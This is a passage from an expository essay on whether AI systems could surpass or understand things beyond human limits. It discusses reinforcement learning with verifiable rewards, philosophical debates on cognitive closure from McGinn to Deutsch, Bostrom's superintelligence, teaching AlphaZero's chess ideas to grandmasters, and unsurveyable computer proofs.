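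The third model did not pass 1500. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in its data. But all three models ended up at about the same level, so the reason may instead be that models of this size cannot play much better, whatever data they learn from. 1500 is also only the rating Lichess gives new players, so the experiment does not show that voting can take a model past the world's best players.

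A model can also benefit from people who know different things. Suppose one player knows the right move and another picks at random from ten. If their choices are averaged, the right move has a 55% chance and each of the others has 5%, so the most likely move is correct. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this skill selection, and calls the removal of scattered errors skill denoising. In its third category, skill generalisation, which is the most important for research, a model combines what different people know to do something none of them could. In the paper's experiments with simulated experts, several kinds of variety in the data helped models go beyond their sources.

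Another weakness in the argument is that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. A teacher who sets an exercise can multiply two prime numbers, write down the product, and put the primes in the answer key. A model has to factor the product to predict the key.

Taking the majority answer does not correct mistakes that most people make. If each of five players were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right just 32% of the time. A model that learned only by imitation might therefore lose the errors that vary between people but keep the ones that most people share. A human limit could carry over to a network in this way even if the network did not resemble the brain.

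### Learning from answers that a program can check

Engineers can get around this problem by rewarding a model for being right instead of for sounding like a person. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model tries a problem many times, and a program checks each final answer. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. As with AlphaZero, this doesn't require human solutions.

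In July 2025, an OpenAI model scored 35 of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. The company's researchers credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and longer thinking, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). Researchers disagree about whether such training creates new abilities or only makes a model more reliable at using abilities it already has.

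Much of the dispute is about a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tested models on several sets of mathematics problems before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better when allowed a few attempts at each problem, but the original models caught up and then passed them when allowed tens or hundreds.

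Suppose, for example, that a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time before training. After training, it solves one of them 80% of the time and never solves the other. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5% to 40%. With 100 attempts at each problem, however, the original model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only one. Training would have made the model more reliable but reduced the range of problems it could solve.

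*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects that a model with many attempts can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. For example, if the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, 1,000 random guesses will include it 63% of the time. When the researchers counted only attempts whose reasoning was also correct, the trained models did better than the base models at every number of attempts.

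*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that models can build new abilities out of simpler ones. This responds to the objection that training seems able to strengthen only what a model can already do, since the model gets no reward for a solution it never produces. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and the model gets each step right half the time. It will complete the solution about once in 1,000 attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its accuracy to 90% per step, it will succeed 35% of the time. The model can then solve a problem that was practically out of reach, just by becoming more reliable at each step.

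The dispute was still open in October 2026, when *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) traced the gain from training to a few decisions that the model would not have made before it. The paper also described a finding that starting the answer with a word such as "Alright" recovers much of the gain in one family of models, which suggests that training had not mostly taught the models new mathematics.

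The difference may matter less than it seems for the question of human limits. Alpöge's use of Stepanov's idea suggests that combining known methods can settle an unsolved problem. A model could therefore go beyond the people whose work it learned from just by finding such combinations much more reliably than they do.

The proof checker Lean can reject a false proof even if every mathematician would have believed it, so training with Lean can correct an error that all people share. No program can check in the same way whether a novel is good or a policy is wise. For such questions, engineers still depend on human judgement to decide which answers to reward, so training can reward errors that people share.

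## Whether machines could understand what humans cannot

The proofs that AI systems found in 2026 were new to mathematicians, but nobody has shown that mathematicians could never understand them. If there are truths that humans cannot understand, as some philosophers suspect, a machine with a different kind of mind might understand them. Others think that a person with enough time and memory could understand anything that a machine could.

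### Minds with a fixed scope

The philosopher Colin McGinn coined the term "cognitive closure". In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a type of mind closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts could never let it grasp that property or theory. He argues that monkeys can grasp things that rats cannot, and that people can grasp things that monkeys cannot, such as electrons. Because human minds are also products of biology, he sees no reason to expect them to be open to everything.

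He does not think closed truths are supernatural. To show this, he imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived. Such a mind could watch sugar dissolve in tea and wonder where the sugar went, but it could never form the idea of a molecule, so dissolving would always seem mysterious to it, even though chemistry explains it.

McGinn is sure that some natural property of the brain explains how it produces conscious experience, but he argues that people cannot discover this property by examining their own experience or by observing the brain. He adds that a complete theory of consciousness would presumably explain what it is like for a bat to perceive by echoes, which people seem unable to know.

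The linguist Noam Chomsky similarly distinguishes problems, which people can in principle solve, from mysteries, which they cannot. He considers it a truism that human understanding has limits, and he compares these limits to those on language learning. The inborn abilities that help a child learn any human language would make some other possible languages unlearnable. In Griffiths's terms, a strong inductive bias helps with some things and hinders others.

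If McGinn and Chomsky are right, what a network can understand depends on its structure and training. It could understand truths that people cannot, yet miss some that people grasp easily. A network that closely resembled a brain would be more likely to understand the same things people can. A machine would probably not be able to understand everything either. According to *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020), the philosopher Jerry Fodor held that every finite thinking system has some structure that restricts what it can think.

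### People as universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). The forum post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes his reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch answers that brains are universal computers, so they differ from other computers only in speed and memory, both of which people have extended for centuries with pencil and paper and can extend further. If Rees means an inability that no extra hardware could fix, Deutsch thinks he is claiming that the world cannot be explained, which Deutsch considers no better than believing in the Greek gods.

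*Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019) applies this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a program that can create new explanations as people do. An AGI might think faster than a person, but technology could speed up human thought to match. Deutsch therefore rejects the worry that AGIs could ever be as far beyond people as people are beyond insects.

For Deutsch, then, a network either cannot create explanations at all or can create the same ones as a person. In 2019 he put every existing AI in the first group and argued that training a program to meet a fixed objective could not produce an AGI. Networks trained that way have since helped to prove famous conjectures. Deutsch could reply that finding a proof is not explaining something, but he would then need to say what a mathematician does that these systems do not.

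Deutsch's charge that Rees appeals to the supernatural is unconvincing, because an explanation can exist without people being able to grasp it. Atoms are not supernatural just because chimpanzees have no theory of them. Deutsch gives a better argument in Patel's interview *David Deutsch*. Anyone can say of any unsolved problem that people will never solve it, so the claim deserves no weight without a specific reason, like the proofs that certain mathematical questions are undecidable. This is a fair demand, but it only puts the burden of proof on McGinn's side. It doesn't show that people can understand everything, and Deutsch accepts that no experiment could refute his theory.

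### Knowing a theory without picturing it

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that McGinn conflates two kinds of failure. In representational closure, people can never produce the true theory of something. In psychological closure, they can never grasp that theory intuitively, even if they have it. McGinn claims the first kind, but Vlerick and Boudry think his evidence, such as our bewilderment when we think about consciousness, supports only the second.

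Boudry and his co-authors use the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, as an example. Hardly anyone can picture one, but it is easy to work out its properties. A square that slides out of its plane traces a cube, and a cube that slides in a fourth direction traces a tesseract. The cube has 12 edges at the start and 12 at the end, and each of its 8 corners traces one more along the way, so a tesseract has

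2 × 12 + 8 = 32 edges

Quantum mechanics is a more important example. Physicists use it to make extremely accurate predictions about particles that can be in a combination of two places at once, which nobody can really imagine. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* treats this as a sign that physics is already running into the limits of the human mind. Vlerick and Boudry conclude instead that such limits need not stop science. Both accept that physicists can make these predictions, but they disagree about whether that counts as understanding.

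Intuition can also improve. Boudry and colleagues point out that experienced physicists often sense that a quantum calculation has gone wrong before they find the mistake. They also note that people once found it absurd that the Earth moves or that invisible organisms can kill.

McGinn can answer part of this, because he argues that people have no route to the property that explains consciousness, not just that they find it baffling. He rules out introspection, perception, and proposing something unobserved because it would explain what people observe, which is how scientists arrived at atoms. He thinks ideas introduced to explain physical observations will only ever describe more physical things, so they will never explain experience. He assumes that people form such ideas by extending what they perceive, as when they picture molecules as very small objects. But a quantum state is hardly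 a small version of anything people perceive, so new ideas may go further than he allows. Vlerick and Boudry's criticism weakens the part of McGinn's case that relies on bafflement but, as they acknowledge, doesn't show that his conclusion is false.

### Tools and colleagues

McGinn and Chomsky mostly discuss what one unaided brain can do. Boudry and colleagues object that people rarely do science alone and without tools. A detector can turn ultraviolet light, which nobody can see, into something visible. Mathematics, computers and other people extend thinking in a similar way. Probably no single physicist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but the physicists who worked on it understand it collectively.

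Boudry and colleagues therefore argue that anyone who claims a truth is closed to people would have to show that no possible combination of tools and collaborators, including ones nobody has invented yet, could bring people any closer to it. They think research is more likely to slow down gradually than to stop suddenly.

They also imagine alien scientists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens might have concluded that humans would never understand curved space, because human brains had evolved among slow, medium-sized objects. Humans have since come to understand it, although their brains have changed little.

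The example is a good warning against inferring too much from evolution. But the history of science is a biased sample, because it records only the problems that people solved or at least noticed. Any truths that people cannot even ask about would not appear in it. The aliens could also have made a hundred other correct predictions of this kind, and we would have no way of knowing.

### Whether people are like monkeys

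Some philosophers object that McGinn's comparison with animals leaves out language. A monkey cannot ask what electrons are, but people can ask how the brain produces experience. Uriah Kriegel argues that understanding a question includes understanding its possible answers, so anyone who understands a question can understand its answer. Daniel Dennett makes the point with Borges's imaginary library, which contains every possible book. One of those books must be the best explanation of consciousness in short, grammatical English sentences. Dennett asks why people who can understand each sentence couldn't understand the book.

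Demircioglu (2016) defends McGinn in *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure*, arguing that animals are closed to some properties for reasons unrelated to whether they can understand questions, and that people might be closed to some properties in the same way. Many philosophers think, for instance, that we understand the question of what it is like to be a bat but can never know the answer. If they are right, people can ask a question without being able to grasp its answer.

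Another weakness of Dennett's library example is that someone can follow every sentence of a long argument without seeing how it works as a whole. The best book on consciousness might also be too long to read if it were written in short English sentences.

Demircioglu claims only that the comparison with monkeys makes human cognitive closure plausible enough to take seriously. He likens the comparison to Reid's argument about life on other planets. This is a sensible reading of McGinn, but it leaves McGinn's argument with the same weakness as Reid's. Nobody knows which features of a monkey's mind keep it from understanding electrons, so nobody knows whether human minds share them.

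### Finite minds and added hardware

A universal computer needs enough memory and time for its task, and a person has limited amounts of both. Under the post about Deutsch, one commenter argued that these limits on quantity are in effect limits on kind, because they restrict which theories a person can consider at all. For example, someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through about 2.6 billion words in 60 years. If the shortest statement of some theory took 10 billion words, nobody could read it, let alone understand it.

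Paper would not help much here, since it stores words without making anyone read faster. Deutsch proposes improving the brain itself. He told Patel that whatever technology lets a machine think faster could also let people think faster. He said an artificial device could also do the job of any special brain part that a machine or an alien might have and people lack, because such a part would only compute which signals to send to the rest of the brain. Patel doubted that people could expand the brain's speed and memory so easily, and no existing implant comes close to doing this.

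Other commenters asked who would be doing the understanding. A person with a notebook could carry out a huge calculation step by step without knowing what the result meant. One commenter accepted that he might come to understand anything if new hardware gradually became part of his mind. But he thought this future self couldn't explain everything to his present self, just as he couldn't explain semiconductor physics to his kindergarten self.

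Deutsch guesses that an ape could run the program of a human mind if someone made intricate changes to its neurons. By that standard, quantum theory isn't closed even to chimpanzees. McGinn, however, defines closure by what a mind can grasp with the abilities it has. He could therefore be right about human minds as they are, even if Deutsch is right about what they could become.

Deutsch would say that people differ from apes because they already have the right program and lack only speed and memory. His argument about universal computers doesn't establish this. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, the psychologist Steven Pinker objects that a universal machine cannot do much until someone equips it for particular tasks. Deutsch agrees, and says that it mainly lacks knowledge, which someone has to create. But his disagreement with McGinn is about whether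 people can create the knowledge to explain everything.

Deutsch also claims that people and AIs will always be equal "in every important sense". In a discussion with readers of *Scott Aaronson on AI safety*, Häggström (2022) replies that by the same reasoning he could never lose a chess game to Magnus Carlsen, since he is a universal explainer too. One reader answered, correctly, that Deutsch had never claimed people were sure to win such contests. But Häggström is right that two minds could have the same range in principle and still differ enormously in what they can do in a given time.

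### Quality superintelligence

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes three ways a machine could surpass people. It might think like a person but much faster, or consist of many minds that together outdo any existing group. Or it might think at least as fast as a person and vastly better, which he calls quality superintelligence. He compares this last advantage to the one people have over other animals, such as chimpanzees, which would not invent algebra even if they lived a thousand times faster.

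Bostrom also suggests that adding workers cannot always make up for a lack of talent. Marcel Proust wrote *In Search of Lost Time* largely alone, and an office building full of mediocre writers probably could not have produced anything as good. A machine might have talents that no person has, just as people have a talent for complex language that other animals lack.

Bostrom adds that any of the three kinds of superintelligence could eventually build the other two. Deutsch similarly claims that technology can even out differences between minds, but Bostrom starts with minds that are already superhuman.

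A machine could have quality superintelligence without cognitive closure, that is, without having ideas that people are incapable of understanding. Most people who understand calculus could never have invented it. Likewise, people could understand a machine's discoveries once it explained them, even if no person would ever have made them. Researchers have to test whether people can do this by trying to teach them what a machine has learned.

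### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero is well suited to testing whether machines could understand what humans cannot, because it learned chess from its own games and may use ideas that human players lack. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, described how they looked for such ideas and taught them to grandmasters.

They began with positions where AlphaZero's search had clearly preferred one line of play to another. They recorded the network's internal activity, a long list of numbers, for the preferred line (*z*⁺) and for the rejected one (*z*⁻). They then looked for a simple set of weights *v* such that

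v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

all the way along the two lines. These weights pick out something that the preferred line has more of. In a familiar case it might be the safety of the king, but the researchers wanted ideas that were not familiar.

To find ideas that might be new to humans, the researchers kept only those that fitted patterns in AlphaZero's games better than patterns in human games. To check that each idea could be taught, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it. They kept the idea if the weaker version then chose the stronger version's moves more often in new positions.

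In the experiment, four grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in a set of positions, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same ideas. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set, though some improved more than others.

Four players are too few to estimate how much grandmasters in general would gain. Some of the improvement may also have come from practice with unusual positions, and there was no comparison group that studied other strong moves to test this. A player can learn to find a kind of move without being able to say why it works, so better scores are only indirect evidence of understanding.

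How the researchers chose the ideas matters more for the dispute about closure, because they discarded any idea that a weaker network could not learn from examples. The discarded ideas may have included the ones that people would find hardest. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can learn some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas, but it provides little evidence about the rest. Researchers could look for closure by trying to teach grandmasters the discarded ideas. Even repeated failure would not prove closure, since a better teacher might succeed.

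### Proofs that no one can survey

Some proofs are too long for anyone to read. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to settle whether every whole number could be coloured red or blue so that no trio satisfying *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5, was all one colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. The proof took up about 200 terabytes, and a second program checked it.

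One computer-generated proof is so long that a person reading a thousand characters a minute without a break would need about 380,000 years to finish it. Philosophers have argued about such cases since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that no mathematician could survey their whole proof, so people had to accept the theorem partly on the basis of a computer experiment.

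Mathematicians, though, already accept many results they have not checked themselves. The classification of finite simple groups, a major result in algebra, fills thousands of pages by about a hundred authors, and most people who use it trust those authors. A well-tested program makes fewer mistakes than a tired referee. It is reasonable to say people know the colouring result is true, the way they know many things from reliable instruments.

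Knowing that a theorem is true is much less than understanding it. As with the Riemann proof, a large enough group of people could share out the 200 terabytes and check every step without understanding any better why the colouring fails at 7,825. Vlerick and Boudry's distinction doesn't quite cover this case. A physicist who cannot picture a quantum state can still use the theory to work out new results, but someone who knows only that a program accepted a proof can do little more than rely on the theorem.

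The computer worked through an enormous number of cases without using any better idea than people had, and there may be no deeper reason for anyone to find. An unreadable proof is therefore poor evidence that machines can understand what people cannot. A machine that used a new idea to solve many different problems would be better evidence, especially if people still could not learn to use the idea after long, patient teaching.

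The answer also depends on whether the machine counts as one of our tools. Boudry and colleagues allow people to use any device that extends their minds when judging what is within human reach. If that includes an AI that does all the thinking, then whatever it discovers is within human reach by definition, even if no person ever understands it. To keep the question meaningful, we have to ask what people can understand after the machine has explained it as well as it can.
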